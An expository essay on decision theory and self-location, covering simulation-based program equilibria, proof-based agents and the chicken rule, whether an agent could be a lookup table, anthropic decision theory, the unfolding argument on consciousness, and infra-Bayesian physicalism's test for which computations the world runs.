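Proofs are of little help if the opponent is something like a large neural network, because it is very hard to prove anything about its behaviour. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies programs that simulate their opponents instead. The simplest, which Oesterheld proposed in 2019, cooperates immediately with some small probability, ε. Otherwise it simulates its opponent playing against it, and cooperates if the simulated opponent does.

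The random element prevents an endless series of simulations. If each program has a 5% chance (ε) of cooperating without running a simulation, two such programs run an average of 19 nested simulations before one cooperates immediately. Each earlier program in the series then copies that cooperation. These programs respond in the same way to opponents that act the same way, whatever the opponents' code looks like.

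The price is that the program cooperates 5% of the time with an opponent that always defects. That opponent wins an average of $51,000 at Yudkowsky and Soares's payoffs:

0.05 × $1,001,000 + 0.95 × $1,000 = $51,000

An opponent that always cooperates wins $1,000,000, so defecting still doesn't pay.

The method fails with three players because each simulation would start an average of 1.9 new ones. Cooper and colleagues solve this by controlling the random numbers that simulated programs receive, so that each level of simulation is closer to stopping. If the players share a source of random numbers, the new programs can achieve any outcome that gives every player more than the others could limit them to. Cooper and colleagues also proved that without a shared source, simulation can't sustain every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can.

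An agent that can't read or simulate the other program might still test it on sample inputs. An earlier calculation showed that a few dozen matching rows can be strong evidence that a table is a recording of the agent rather than a series of coin tosses. The evidence is much weaker if someone may have designed the other program to pass the tests. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if each player can change what its program does without changing what the other player observes, program equilibria have the same outcomes as the ordinary game, so both players defect in the prisoner's dilemma. Tests can deter defection only if the other program can't tell them apart from the real game.

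### Finding one's own influence by proof

FairBot's rule is specific to the prisoner's dilemma, but proof-based updateless decision theory uses the same kind of search for any decision. Dai's original proposal relied on an unspecified "mathematical intuition module" to work out what follows from a choice. Vladimir Slepnev replaced the module with a search for proofs, and Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs* explains what such an agent controls.

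Nesov describes the world as a program that takes no inputs and outputs the agent's payoff. In Newcomb's problem, this program runs the agent's program to get the choice and a second program to get the prediction, then computes the payoff from both.

The predictor's program always gives the same output as the agent's, but doesn't have to resemble it in any other way. An agent that searched the world program for its own code would find its own choice but not the prediction, so it would regard the prediction as fixed and take both boxes. Nesov concludes that a problem's description shouldn't specify which parts of the world depend on the agent. The agent should start out "nowhere and everywhere" and prove which parts depend on it.

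For example, suppose the agent's program and the predictor's both begin with the same search for proofs about what the agent would win. The search ends when it has found a payoff for taking one box, *u*₁, and a payoff for taking two, *u*₂. The programs finish differently:

- The agent's program checks whether *u*₁ is greater than *u*₂. If so, it outputs "one box", and otherwise "two boxes".
- The predictor's program subtracts *u*₂ from *u*₁. If the result is positive, it outputs "one box", and otherwise "two boxes".

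The search can find the payoffs as follows:

1. For any two numbers, the first is greater than the second exactly when subtracting the second from the first gives a positive result. The two programs therefore have the same output, whatever the search finds.
2. If the agent takes one box, the predictor's program outputs "one box". The opaque box is full, and the payoff is $1,000,000.
3. If the agent takes two boxes, the predictor's program outputs "two boxes". The opaque box is empty, and the payoff is $1,000.

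The agent therefore takes one box. It proved that the two outputs are equal before it knew what either would be, and without running the predictor's program.

*Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs* gives this job to a separate part of the agent, the "correlator", which looks for structural similarities between two programs' source codes to prove that their outputs are equal. Similar structure is then a clue to matching behaviour rather than a requirement. In the example, the shared search makes the proof easy despite the different final steps.

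### Misleading proofs about actions not taken

Schwarz doubted that anyone could make impossible suppositions precise, because in standard logic "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false. An agent that could prove that it won't take two boxes could therefore prove any claim about the payoff it would get if it took them.

This can lead an agent to a bad choice even if everything it proves is true. Suppose it can take either $5 or $10. It searches for proofs until it has proved a payoff for each action, then takes the action with the higher payoff. Let M be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing".

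Suppose the search is ordered so that if M has a proof, the agent finds it before proving any other payoffs. It then takes the $5. The first half of M is true because the agent gets $5, and the second half is true because the agent doesn't take the $10. So if M is provable, M is true. If Peano arithmetic can prove this implication, then it proves M by Löb's theorem, which also enables two FairBots to cooperate. The agent therefore finds the proof and makes the worse choice, taking the $5.

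A comment on Nesov's post describes a remedy called the chicken rule. If the agent proves that it won't take a certain action, it immediately takes that action. The proof's conclusion would then be false, so an agent that can prove only true statements never finds such a proof. The rule also blocks the argument for M. Peano arithmetic can no longer prove that finding M leads the agent to take the $5, because it can't rule out that the agent will first find a proof that it won't take the $10, and so take the $10. However, if the agent searches only for proofs up to some length, the rule doesn't exclude longer ones.

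Under the chicken rule, an agent that can prove only true statements can't prove that a counterpart's lookup table matches its own choice if it can also read the table's entry. Suppose it reads "cooperate" and proves that the entry matches its choice. It has then proved that it won't defect, so the rule makes it defect, and the match it proved is false.

The result of the game against the recorded table then depends on what the world program includes. If it includes only the finished table, the agent regards the entry as fixed, defects and wins $1,000, as an agent using the structure criterion would. If it also includes the earlier step in which someone runs the agent to fill in the table, the agent can prove that the entry will match whatever it chooses, so it cooperates and wins $1,000,000.

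An agent that relies on proofs can use provable behaviour in place of both identical code and identical causal structure. It can cooperate with a compiled version of itself, or with a stranger's program whose method it can analyse. But if a stranger's program always matches the agent and no proof of this is within reach, a DupocBot-like agent defects and wins $1,000, as it would under the structure criterion. At these payoffs, an agent that could act on probabilities would need only a chance of more than 1 in 1,000 that the other program's choice follows its own. Barasz and colleagues listed using probabilities instead of proofs as an open problem.

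## Could the agent itself be the lookup table?

An agent may prove that a lookup table's entry will match its choice and still wonder whether it could be that table. A written forecast is an easier case. Suppose a psychologist who has studied how Ana makes decisions writes "Ana will take one box" on a card. Under functional decision theory, his forecast depends on her choice. But the card takes in no evidence and selects no action, so neither Ana nor anyone else deciding between the boxes could be the card.

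A lookup table is a less clear case, because it has an input. If it receives the same signals as the agent, it gives the same action. The agent can't tell its own position from the table's by its signals and action alone.

### Control and self-location

An agent finds out what it controls by asking what would be different if its decision were different, and it finds out where it might be by asking which systems have the same evidence it has. Systems can share all their evidence without any link between their actions. Suppose two people with amnesia wake up in identical rooms, and each tosses a coin to decide whether to press a button. Neither can tell which room she is in, but the two tosses are independent.

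The reverse is also possible. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, mention a twin prisoner's dilemma in which the twins wear shoes of different colours. A twin who sees that her shoes are red knows she isn't the one in blue. The colour doesn't affect how either twin reasons about the game, so their choices are still linked.

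A defender of functional decision theory can explain this gap by separating a person from the part of her that makes a particular decision. Many people would do the same short calculation in a simple game, but hardly any two would draw the same picture. A predictor may be able to foresee that Ana will take one box without knowing what she would draw. He has reproduced only the short calculation, which determines both his prediction and her action. His work includes none of her memories or sensations, so she has no reason to think that she is in his notes.

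On this view, what an agent controls depends on its decision procedure, which may run in many places, while its self-location depends on everything it can observe and remember. If two exact copies of Ana sit in identical rooms, there may be no further fact about which of them she is. If so, "Ana" refers to both until they see different things, though she can still ask what number she will find on the door when she leaves.

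A theory can therefore use the function criterion for control and the structure criterion for self-location. The opposite combination is less stable, because an agent who thinks she might be a system must also think she might control it. If Ana thinks she might be the table, she has to consider what the table's output brings about, since that output would be her choice if she were the table. But she can count the table as something she controls without thinking she might be it.

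### The simulation argument for taking one box

Neal's argument that a chooser who may be the predictor's simulation should take one box relies on this possible control. Neal's example gave the two possibilities equal probability, but the argument needs much less. If *p* is her probability of being the simulation and she wants the person outside to end up rich, taking one box is better whenever

*p* × $1,000,000 > (1 − *p*) × $1,000

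so *p* only has to exceed 1/1001.

The argument also works for less accurate predictors. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, the predictor tosses a coin. On tails, he simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation takes one box. On heads, he tosses again to decide whether to fill it. He is right 75% of the time. The probability that the agent is the simulation is 1/4 or 1/3, depending on how the agent counts the places where it might be. Both are far above the threshold, so even a causal decision theorist takes one box.

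The simulation argument differs from functional decision theory, although both recommend taking one box here. Cooper and colleagues point out that in the simulation argument the agent influences either the prediction or the real choice, depending on which system it is, but never both. A functional decision theorist supposes that her decision changes both, and her reasoning doesn't require any uncertainty about whether she is in the simulation.

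If the predictor doesn't simulate anyone, the argument seems to fail. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent might still identify with the prediction, on the grounds that only a system's behavioural or functional properties should matter. Something certain to act exactly as the agent does would then have the same standing as an exact copy. This is the function criterion applied to self-location, and it would cover lookup tables.

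However, probabilities that an agent adopts for this reason may have little to do with where it is. Cooper and colleagues model many kinds of counterpart as though they ran simulations of the agent, and the number of simulations is partly arbitrary. A perfect predictor who runs one simulation could equally be modelled as running two and ignoring the first. In the first model, the agent has a 1/2 chance of being the real participant, and taking one box is worth $499,500 more than taking two. In the second, the chance is 1/3 and the advantage is $333,000. The recommended choice is the same, but the agent's supposed beliefs about its location depend on an arbitrary detail of the model. Cooper and colleagues also proved that the approach can't always recover the best policy if a counterpart's behaviour can jump in response to an arbitrarily small change in the agent's.

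*Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* includes two objections to the idea that the chooser might be a simulation. The first is that she knows she is conscious, and we can stipulate that the simulation isn't. The second is that decision theory usually assumes self-interest, and a self-interested simulation wouldn't care whether somebody outside it gets $1,000,000.

The second objection holds if the agent cares only about the system it happens to be. If the simulation gains nothing from a full box, taking one box could lose the agent $1,000 and would bring it no benefit. Neal's version avoids this by assuming that the chooser cares about the real participant.

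The first objection is harder to assess. If consciousness affects how Ana chooses, a simulation without it may predict her wrongly. If it doesn't, an accurate simulation will go through the same reasoning, including the step "I am conscious, so I am not the simulation", and choose two boxes. Ana's conclusion that she is not the simulation could still be true and justified, but only if her experience gives her evidence that the simulation doesn't have. Whether she can rule out being a lookup table also depends on whether her experience counts as evidence in this way.

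### One agent and nine tables

Suppose world A contains one running agent. World B contains one running agent and nine lookup tables, and nine clerks are looking up the same input the agent is receiving. The agent initially considers the two worlds equally likely and knows nothing else about its situation.

Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, sets out two rules that philosophers commonly use for such cases. Under the self-sampling assumption, an observer keeps the ordinary probability of each world it could be in, then treats itself as a random member of its reference class in that world. The reference class is the group of observers it might have been. Under the self-indication assumption, an observer treats itself as a random one of all the observers that might exist, so a world gains probability in proportion to how many observers it contains.

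If tables count as observers, world A has one and world B has ten. By the self-indication assumption, the probability of world B is

(½ × 10) / (½ × 10 + ½ × 1) = 10/11

and nine of the ten observers there are tables, so the probability of being a table is 9/11. By the self-sampling assumption, world B keeps its probability of 1/2, and the probability of being a table is 1/2 × 9/10, or 9/20. If tables don't count, each world has one observer and the two rules agree.

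| | Probability of world B | Probability of being a table |
|---|---|---|
| Tables count, self-indication | 10/11 | 9/11 |
| Tables count, self-sampling | 1/2 | 9/20 |
| Tables don't count, either rule | 1/2 | 0 |

So the criterion affects what the agent believes about the world as well as about itself, at least under self-indication. Under self-sampling, someone who rejects lookup tables can leave them out of the reference class, but that choice needs the same justification as the structure criterion.

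With *n* tables in world B, the self-indication assumption gives world B a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which leads to stranger results when tables are easy to make. A clerk who looks up only one input needs a table with only one row, which fits on a slip of paper. Suppose an experimenter tosses a coin, and if it lands heads, a million clerks each read one such slip. An agent that counts the slips as itself should then be about a million to one sure of heads before seeing the coin. Under self-sampling, the agent stays at even odds about the coin, but thinks it is almost certainly a slip of paper if the coin landed heads.

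An agent can exclude the slips by requiring a match on all inputs, as the function criterion does. But when a clerk reads one row of a complete table, the unread rows play no part, and the clerk would find the same word without them. It is odd for those rows to determine whether the agent might be the table. They are clearly useful for assessing control, though, because they help show whether the table's output follows the agent's policy or matches it by chance.

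### Choosing without these probabilities

Armstrong argues that an agent can often decide what to do without settling any of these probabilities. The main example is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday, and if the coin landed tails, they erase her memory of that day and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, the self-sampling assumption gives tails a probability of 1/2 and the self-indication assumption gives it 2/3.

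Suppose that at each waking she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. She can't tell the wakings apart, so she will make the same choice each time. If all the money goes to a single cause, her expected profit at price *x* is

½ × 2(1 − *x*) − ½ × *x* = 1 − 3*x*/2

On Sunday she would therefore want her later selves to buy at any price below £2/3. If she cares instead about the average profit per waking, the second purchase adds nothing and the limit is £1/2. These limits match the two assumptions, but she reached them using only the coin's ordinary probability, the link between her choices, and what she values.

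Armstrong's anthropic decision theory extends this method to agents that aren't identical. A linking is a restriction on the combinations of choices that two agents can make, such as "both will choose alike". It is self-confirming if believing it leads both agents to choose in a way that makes it true. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents who believe they will choose alike both cooperate, so they do choose alike. If they believe they will choose differently, both defect, so the belief is false. An agent that follows anthropic decision theory accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, then picks the best policy given that linking.

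The method also applies to the nine tables. Let the coupon pay $1 in world B, and suppose that each clerk buys one if the table's entry is "buy", with all profits going to the agent's favourite cause. If the entries match the agent's choice, its expected profit is

½ × 10(1 − *x*) − ½ × *x* = 5 − 5.5*x*

so it should pay up to 10/11 of a dollar, or about 91 cents. If the clerks throw the results away, the limit is 50 cents. The agent needs to know what the clerks do and whether the entries follow its choice. It doesn't need to know whether a table can be an observer.

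The choice between the two assumptions also stops mattering for an agent with this kind of goal. Armstrong notes that an evidential decision theorist who uses self-sampling generally acts like a causal decision theorist who uses self-indication. In this case, both would pay up to 91 cents. The evidential theorist gives world B a probability of only 1/2 but counts the payoff from all ten purchases, while the causal theorist gives it 10/11 and counts the payoff from one.

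Other disagreements remain. An agent that wants to increase total wellbeing has to decide whether a table benefits when its clerk makes a profit on its behalf. If it does, the limit is 91 cents, and if it doesn't, the limit is 50 cents. The dispute about what tables are has become one about who can be better off. A selfish agent has a similar problem. Armstrong finds that a selfish Beauty pays up to £2/3 if she cares about whoever is physically continuous with her, and up to £1/2 if she cares about whoever is psychologically continuous with her.

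The theory also leaves open which criterion of control is right. A table has no beliefs, so it can't accept a linking, although its entries may record the choices of an agent that did. More than one linking can also be self-confirming. Armstrong observes that causal decision theorists can be seen as accepting a linking of their own, that the other agent will maximise as if the two decisions were independent. This linking also comes true when both agents believe it.

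### Could the agent find out what it is?

An argument from the science of consciousness suggests that an agent couldn't tell whether it is a lookup table by examining its own thinking. The argument compares recurrent networks, in which signals can loop back to parts they have already passed through, with feedforward networks, in which signals travel in one direction only. The three-signal counter is recurrent because it feeds its running total back into the next addition. An engineer could unfold it into three separate adders in a row, each of which adds one signal and passes on the total. The new circuit is feedforward, but it always gives the same action as the counter.

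Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, apply this idea to theories on which a system is conscious because of its causal structure. Their main target is integrated information theory, which measures consciousness by a quantity, φ, that depends on how a system's parts affect one another. Feedforward systems have a φ of zero, so on this theory they are never conscious. Their argument has four premises:

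1. The science of consciousness relies on physical measurements based on people's reports of their experience.
2. For any recurrent system, there is a feedforward system with the same input-output function, and vice versa.
3. No experiment can distinguish two such systems unless it measures their internal workings.
4. Researchers can't assume from the start that some kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because its connection with consciousness is what they are trying to discover.

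According to the unfolding argument, causal structure theories are false if unfolded systems can be conscious and untestable if they can't be, because no experiment could show that such systems can't be conscious.

The second premise rests on theorems showing that networks of either kind can approximate any input-output function to any desired accuracy, though the feedforward version usually needs many more neurons. Programs of both kinds have played Atari video games at a superhuman level. Doerig and colleagues also imagine a surgeon who replaces the part of a brain that processes sound with a feedforward implant. The implant sends the same signals to the rest of the brain as the original part did, so the patient still says that the rain sounds like music. They show that a system could even report seeing a cat while integrated information theory implies that it is smelling ham.

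Supporters of integrated information theory had already accepted the basic point. *Consciousness* (2014) describes a feedforward system that behaves just like a human, at least over a limited number of time steps, and calls it a "perfect" zombie.

A lookup table is a more extreme replacement. If someone asks the agent whether it is a table, and it replies that it can feel itself thinking, the table's entry for that question contains the same reply. The agent can't settle the matter by asking itself harder questions, because the table has the same answers to those too.

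Looking inside its own hardware would be more informative. An agent that opened its casing and saw adders at work would have evidence that a table normally wouldn't, since a camera pointed at the table would show rows of entries. The agent could then rule out being a table unless someone was feeding the table false pictures. As in the case of the twins with different shoes, the agent would know which system it was, but the table's entry for the game could still depend on the agent's choice. Premise 3 allows such inspection, and premise 4 is only that a researcher can't take what she sees as a sign of consciousness.

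### Replies to the unfolding argument

Usher, Negro and colleagues (2023), in *When philosophical nuance matters*, object that if the unfolding argument rules out theories about physical structure, it also rules out theories about algorithms, including most of cognitive science. They distinguish a system's input-output behaviour from the algorithm that produces it and the physical structure that runs the algorithm. Behaviour determines neither the algorithm nor the structure, so the argument applies to both kinds of theory.

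One such theory is that consciousness arises when the brain makes information widely available through a "global workspace". A lookup table could give the same outputs as a system with a workspace. In a passage that Usher and colleagues quote, Doerig and two of the original co-authors replied that the table also has a global workspace if we define the workspace by its function. Usher and colleagues doubt that the table and the workspace system share an algorithm. If the two share only their behaviour, the reply amounts to behaviourism.

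This dispute shows that an agent has more than two options for self-location. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) separates theories on which preserving the algorithm preserves consciousness from those, such as integrated information theory, that require the same intrinsic cause-effect structure. A silicon chip could meet either condition. But a copy of the agent on an ordinary computer might preserve the algorithm without reproducing the physical structure of the original hardware. The agent could then be that copy on the first kind of theory but not on the second.

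Usher and colleagues also reject the restriction on evidence. They argue that a report is good evidence of experience only if the speaker isn't lying, the link between experience and speech is working, and the speaker resembles us in relevant ways, such as brain structure. A feedforward robot fails the last condition. They add that researchers can test the role of recurrent activity without circularity, by briefly disrupting it in their own brains and noticing whether their experience changes.

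Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, answer that integrated information theory undermines this kind of evidence. If consciousness can vary while everything measurable stays the same, then it has no effect on what people report. Even reports of one's own experience, on which the theory's axioms rest, would then be untrustworthy.

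Neuroscientists can reasonably appeal to human brains because they already know they have human brains. The appeal is less useful to an agent that doesn't know which system it is. It would have to find that out before it could argue that it resembles the systems known to be conscious, and a lookup table with the same behaviour would output the same argument.

Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel generalised the problem using what they call substitutions. A researcher tests a theory of consciousness by comparing what it implies about someone's experience, given data about the brain, with what she infers from that person's reports. If the two can vary independently, someone can substitute a system that gives the same reports but has different insides. This changes the theory's implication but not the researcher's inference, so the theory must be wrong about at least one of the systems. If the reports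 completely fix what the theory implies, the two can never conflict and no test can count against the theory. The function criterion for self-location has this second problem because it always classifies the table and the agent alike, so no output could show that it was mistaken. The unfolding argument therefore weakens the case for excluding tables but provides no evidence that an agent could be one.

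### Swapping one circuit for another

Chalmers connects experience with causal organisation without relying on comparisons between reports from different systems. He supposes that two systems could have the same fine-grained organisation but different experiences, so that a silicon duplicate of part of someone's visual system produced an experience of blue where her neurons produced red. A surgeon could then install the duplicate beside the original and switch between them. Each switch would change her experience from red to blue or back, but her organisation would stay the same, so she would think and say exactly what she would have otherwise, and never notice the change. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes that systems with the same fine-grained organisation have the same experiences.

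If he is right, the agent could be a copy made of different materials, or a compiled version that preserves its structure at the relevant level. But the argument shows only that shared structure is enough, not that it is required. A surgeon could also connect the switch to a lookup table that sends the same signals to the rest of the brain. The patient again says nothing unusual, and the parts of her brain outside the table respond as before. Anyone who thinks such a change couldn't go unnoticed in the first case has some reason to think the same here, which would extend the argument beyond the structure criterion.

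A defender of that criterion can reply that the table, unlike the silicon duplicate, removes processing that may have been part of the experience. The comparison also weakens as the table replaces more of the brain. Once the table has replaced the whole brain, no other part is left that could notice a change or fail to notice one, so the switch is no longer evidence about whether the agent could be the table.

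## How does infra-Bayesian physicalism decide which computations the world runs?

Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published in late 2021, includes an exact test for whether the world runs a given program. Roughly, the world runs a program if the physical facts would be different if the program's output were different. An agent applies this test to its own source code to find out where in the world it might be. The test does not depend on how a system reaches its answers, so it is close to the function criterion, but the two differ in some surprising cases.

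### Beliefs about programs and physics

In this theory, a possible world has two parts. The physical part is a history of everything that happens, described in particles, quantum fields or whatever terms suit the physics. The other part is a computational universe, which assigns an output to every program. For example, a program that multiplies 7 by 9 outputs 63 in one computational universe and 42 in another. Only one assignment is correct, but an agent can't run every program, so it has to consider many that are wrong.

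Some programs never stop and so have no output, but a computational universe assigns them one anyway. Kosoy told Filan that this does no harm, because the agent will never see any evidence about what such a program outputs.

A physicalist hypothesis is a joint belief about the results of computations and the state of the physical world. For example, an agent may not know what 678 × 987 is or what a calculator will display when someone enters it, but still believe that the display will match the product. This link between an arithmetical fact and a physical one lets the agent conclude that the calculator is doing the multiplication.

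The agent's belief is a set of probability distributions rather than a single one, and the agent doesn't regard any of them as more likely than the others. This is called Knightian uncertainty. If the agent has no idea whether a program outputs C or D, the set contains a distribution that assigns probability 1 to C, one that assigns probability 1 to D, and every mixture of the two. The agent judges a policy by its worst expected result across the set. The probabilities in a distribution may add up to less than one, so that the agent can delete some cases without adjusting the rest.

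Such a belief also provides a simple kind of logical counterfactual. To suppose that the program outputs C, the agent keeps only the distributions that give D a probability of zero. Yudkowsky and Soares had no account of how to suppose that a fixed computation gives an output other than its actual one. Here the supposition creates no contradiction in the agent's beliefs, as long as the agent hasn't already ruled out that output.

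### The bridge transform

The agent uses a mathematical operation called the bridge transform to work out which programs the world runs, because a hypothesis doesn't specify them directly. The transform adds a third item to each possible world, the set α of computational universes that the physical history doesn't rule out.

If every computational universe in α gives 63 for 7 × 9, the physical history determines the answer, and the world has carried out the computation, or "realised" it in the theory's terms. If one universe gives 16 and another gives 42, nothing in the physical world can depend on the answer, so nobody has entered 7 × 9 into a working calculator, worked it out in their head or arranged 63 objects in a seven-by-nine grid. If the universes give different answers that are all odd, the world has only partly carried out the computation.

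To define the transform, let Γ be the set of computational universes and Φ the set of physical histories. The hypothesis, Θ, is a set of distributions over pairs (*y*, *x*), where *y* is a computational universe and *x* is a physical history. The bridge transform of Θ is the set of all distributions θ over triples (*y*, α, *x*) that meet two conditions:

1. supp θ ⊆ {(*y*, α, *x*) : *y* ∈ α}
2. pr[χ(*s* × id)θ] ∈ Θ, for every mapping *s* from Γ to Γ

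The first condition is that θ gives probability only to triples in which the physical history does not rule out the actual computational universe, *y*.

The second condition concerns changes to what programs output. The mapping *s* replaces each computational universe *y* with *s*(*y*) and leaves α and *x* unchanged. The operation χ then deletes every triple whose new computational universe lies outside α, and pr drops α from the triples that remain. The hypothesis must already contain the resulting distribution over pairs. In other words, the agent must consider possible any change to the outputs of programs that preserves everything the physical history settles.

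So when a distribution is certain of one triple, the set α can contain a computational universe only if the agent thinks that universe could occur with the triple's physical history.

A computational universe is a list with a separate entry for each program, but the definition lets *s* scramble the whole list at once. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which applies the theory to a simple quantum world, says that allowing every such mapping "doesn't feel fully principled". It adds that its results might survive a change to the definition, because they mainly require that some mapping can turn any computational universe into any other.

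The second condition also explains why ordinary probability isn't enough. Suppose nothing in the physical world depends on a certain program, and the agent assigns probability one half to each of the outputs C and D. If some of D's half belonged to triples that leave the output open, we could change the output in those triples to C. The probability of C would then exceed one half, contradicting the agent's belief. The same argument applies to C's half. The transform therefore treats the output as settled, and the program counts as running even though it has no physical effect. This doesn't happen with a set of distributions, because the set includes one that gives C probability 1 and another that gives D probability 1.

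### Four slips of paper

Suppose a program, r₁, takes no input and outputs either C or D, and a slip of paper has a C or a D written on it. The agent has no idea what r₁ outputs, but has a belief about how the slip is related to that output. The table gives the upper probability that a program is unrealised, which is the highest probability that any distribution in the transformed set gives to the world not running it.

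| What the agent believes | Program | Upper probability that it is unrealised |
|---|---|---|
| The slip copies r₁'s output | r₁ | 0 |
| The slip copies r₁'s output | r₂, an equivalent program | 1 |
| The slip copies r₁'s output, and r₂ always agrees with r₁ | r₂ | 0 |
| The slip has a C on it whatever r₁ outputs | r₁ | 1 |
| The slip copies r₁'s output with 90% reliability | r₁ | 0.2 |

If the slip copies r₁ and has a C on it, α can't contain a computational universe in which r₁ outputs D. If it did, the agent would have to consider it possible that r₁ outputs D while the slip has a C on it, which it has ruled out. The slip therefore settles r₁'s output, so the world runs r₁.

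A second program, r₂, is written differently from r₁ but always gives the same output. There are now four computational universes, CC, CD, DC and DD, where the first letter is r₁'s output and the second is r₂'s. If the agent doesn't know that the programs are equivalent, a slip with a C on it settles only r₁'s output, so CC and CD both remain possible. If the agent's hypothesis includes the fact that they agree, only CC and DD are possible before the agent sees the slip, and the slip leaves only CC. The world then runs both programs, even if the only machine involved was following r₁'s instructions.

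An agent can also be unsure whether two programs are equivalent. Its prior assigns ordinary probabilities to hypotheses, and the agent transforms each hypothesis separately before averaging the results. If the agent gives probability 0.9 to a hypothesis on which r₁ and r₂ agree and 0.1 to one that leaves open whether they agree, the upper probability that r₂ is unrealised is 0.1.

If a factory printed C on the slip without regard to r₁, the slip is compatible with either output of r₁. Both outputs can then be in α, so nothing shows that the world runs r₁, even if r₁ outputs C.

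In the 90% case, a slip with a C on it has a probability of 0.9 if r₁ outputs C and 0.1 if it outputs D. By the second condition, the cases in which the slip has a C on it and r₁'s output is left open can't have a higher probability than the smaller of these numbers, 0.1. The same is true of slips with a D, so the total is at most 0.2. Kosoy and Appel proved a general formula for a program with two possible outputs. The upper probability that it is unrealised is one minus the total variation distance, which measures how far apart the physical probabilities are under the two outputs. Here that distance is

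½ × (|0.9 − 0.1| + |0.1 − 0.9|) = 0.8

The result is intuitive because someone could make a slip that is 90% reliable by copying r₁'s output 80% of the time and tossing a fair coin the other 20%.

By the same formula, a slip that always shows the opposite of r₁'s output gives a distance of 1, so the world certainly runs r₁. This is an important difference from the function criterion, because a machine that always did the opposite of the agent would realise the agent's computation, even though it computes a different function and nobody would call it a copy.

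### What the test implies about lookup tables

Kosoy and Appel don't discuss lookup tables, but their definitions imply how the theory treats them. Take the agent that cooperates if most of its three signals are yes, and suppose someone records its action for all eight combinations of signals. Each of the 2⁸ = 256 possible policies would have led to a different table. The finished table is therefore compatible with only one policy, which determines all eight actions. By the theory's test, the world has run the agent on every combination.

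The test doesn't require the table to go through any of the agent's steps, or anyone to look anything up in it. The table realises more of the agent's computations than a working copy that receives one of the eight combinations of signals and acts once, if nothing else depends on what the copy would have done with the other seven.

The origin of the table matters, as it did in the earlier comparison of recorded and coin-toss tables. If someone filled in the table by tossing coins, every possible table is equally likely whatever the agent's policy is, so even a table that happens to match gives no reason to think that the world runs the agent. But if the agent's hypothesis includes only the match and not the coin tosses, the table has the same status as a recording. The agent avoids this error if it keeps the coin tosses in its description of the world. The theory encourages this, because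 the agent chooses its policy in advance and doesn't discard possibilities as it learns more.

Inner steps can still matter if the agent counts them as outputs of further programs. Suppose one program outputs the action for yes, no, yes and another outputs the final total, and the agent hasn't worked out either output. A stored "cooperate" narrows the total to two or three, while a counter with a memory cell for the total determines it exactly. An agent that cared about these totals could therefore distinguish the counter from the plain table, but not from a table that also displays recorded totals, because the theory doesn't require one total to cause the next.

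### How the agent finds itself

The agent's source code is a program that takes a history of observations and actions and outputs the next action. Suppose the agent wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. In Kosoy's example, the agent considers whether its code would raise its left hand or its right after seeing one. If the physical world would differ depending on which hand the code would raise, the world runs the agent's code with a red room as input, and the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room. The agent doesn't need a separate bridge hypothesis linking its camera to physics.

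To carry out this test, the agent needs its own source code, which it can obtain by quining. The programmer writes a template of the whole program with one gap, stores the template as text inside the program, and adds instructions for filling the gap with a quotation of the template. By following these instructions, the program produces its own complete source code. It can then reason about the code's outputs as it would about any other program's.

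The agent uses its code only to identify which function to look for, and doesn't search the world for matching instructions. A compiled version or a program written by a stranger also counts as running that function if the hypothesis includes the fact that it always agrees with the agent. This differs from CliqueBot, a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of its own text.

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the agent, unlike DupocBot, doesn't need a proof that a stranger's program agrees with it. Suppose the agent wants only to win money and has no idea what the program will do if the two don't agree. It then assumes the worst case, that the program will defect, and the threshold for cooperating is again a 1 in 1,000 chance of agreement.

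Quining may leave the theory without a single recommendation, because different programs can each follow the theory with access to their own code and still choose different policies. Another problem is that people don't know their own source code. Kosoy answers that a person can follow a written procedure that does have access to its own code.

### Histories the agent has lived through

In Dai's updateless decision theory, an agent chooses what its program outputs for each input, including inputs that contain false memories. Kosoy told Filan that this would prevent an agent from learning, because it could never rely on its memories. Someone might be running a copy of it that started with those memories.

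Kosoy and Appel therefore limit what the agent takes responsibility for. The agent counts an action as its own choice only if the world also runs its code at every earlier point in the history leading up to that action, and the earlier actions are ones it would have taken. Suppose someone starts a copy of the agent with a false memory of robbing a bank. If the agent would never have robbed the bank, it treats whatever that copy does as an outside event. Sleep and anaesthesia don't prevent the agent from counting later actions as its own, because the record of observations and actions resumes where it stopped.

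The agent can also run programs on an outside computer, and it takes responsibility only in histories where that computer has always given correct outputs. Kosoy and Appel call the whole definition tentative. When they proposed it, their only result in its favour was that the definition never depends on what a policy does after an impossible history.

This rule still places the agent in some odd locations. Suppose the psychologist writes "Ana will take one box" on a card, but nobody ever offers her the boxes. If what he wrote depends on the output of Ana's decision function, the card settles what she would do if offered them. She has really lived through everything up to the offer, so the theory implies that the world runs her with the boxes in front of her. Infra-Bayesian physicalism therefore doesn't allow the earlier separation of control from self-location, because a physical record of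 her decision is enough for her to be in the situation.

A complete recorded table goes further because it contains whole lives. Kosoy describes a selfish agent as one that wants the world to run its code with pleasant inputs, such as a nice bath and tasty food. A table that covers the bath and every moment leading up to it satisfies this wish, even if no bath takes place. Kosoy and Appel accept a similar result for simulations. If a predictor simulates a selfish agent in a situation that never arises, the agent can suffer the losses of that situation. Anyone who finds the result absurd for the table but not for the simulation needs a reason to distinguish them, and the theory doesn't supply one.

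### Counting copies

In this theory, the world either runs the agent with a certain history or it doesn't, so running 80 exact copies is no different from running one. Kosoy defends this by arguing that it isn't clear where one copy ends and the next begins. Two servers might seem to be two copies, whether they are in separate rooms or side by side, but a single computer can also calculate every byte twice to guard against errors, or use thicker wires.

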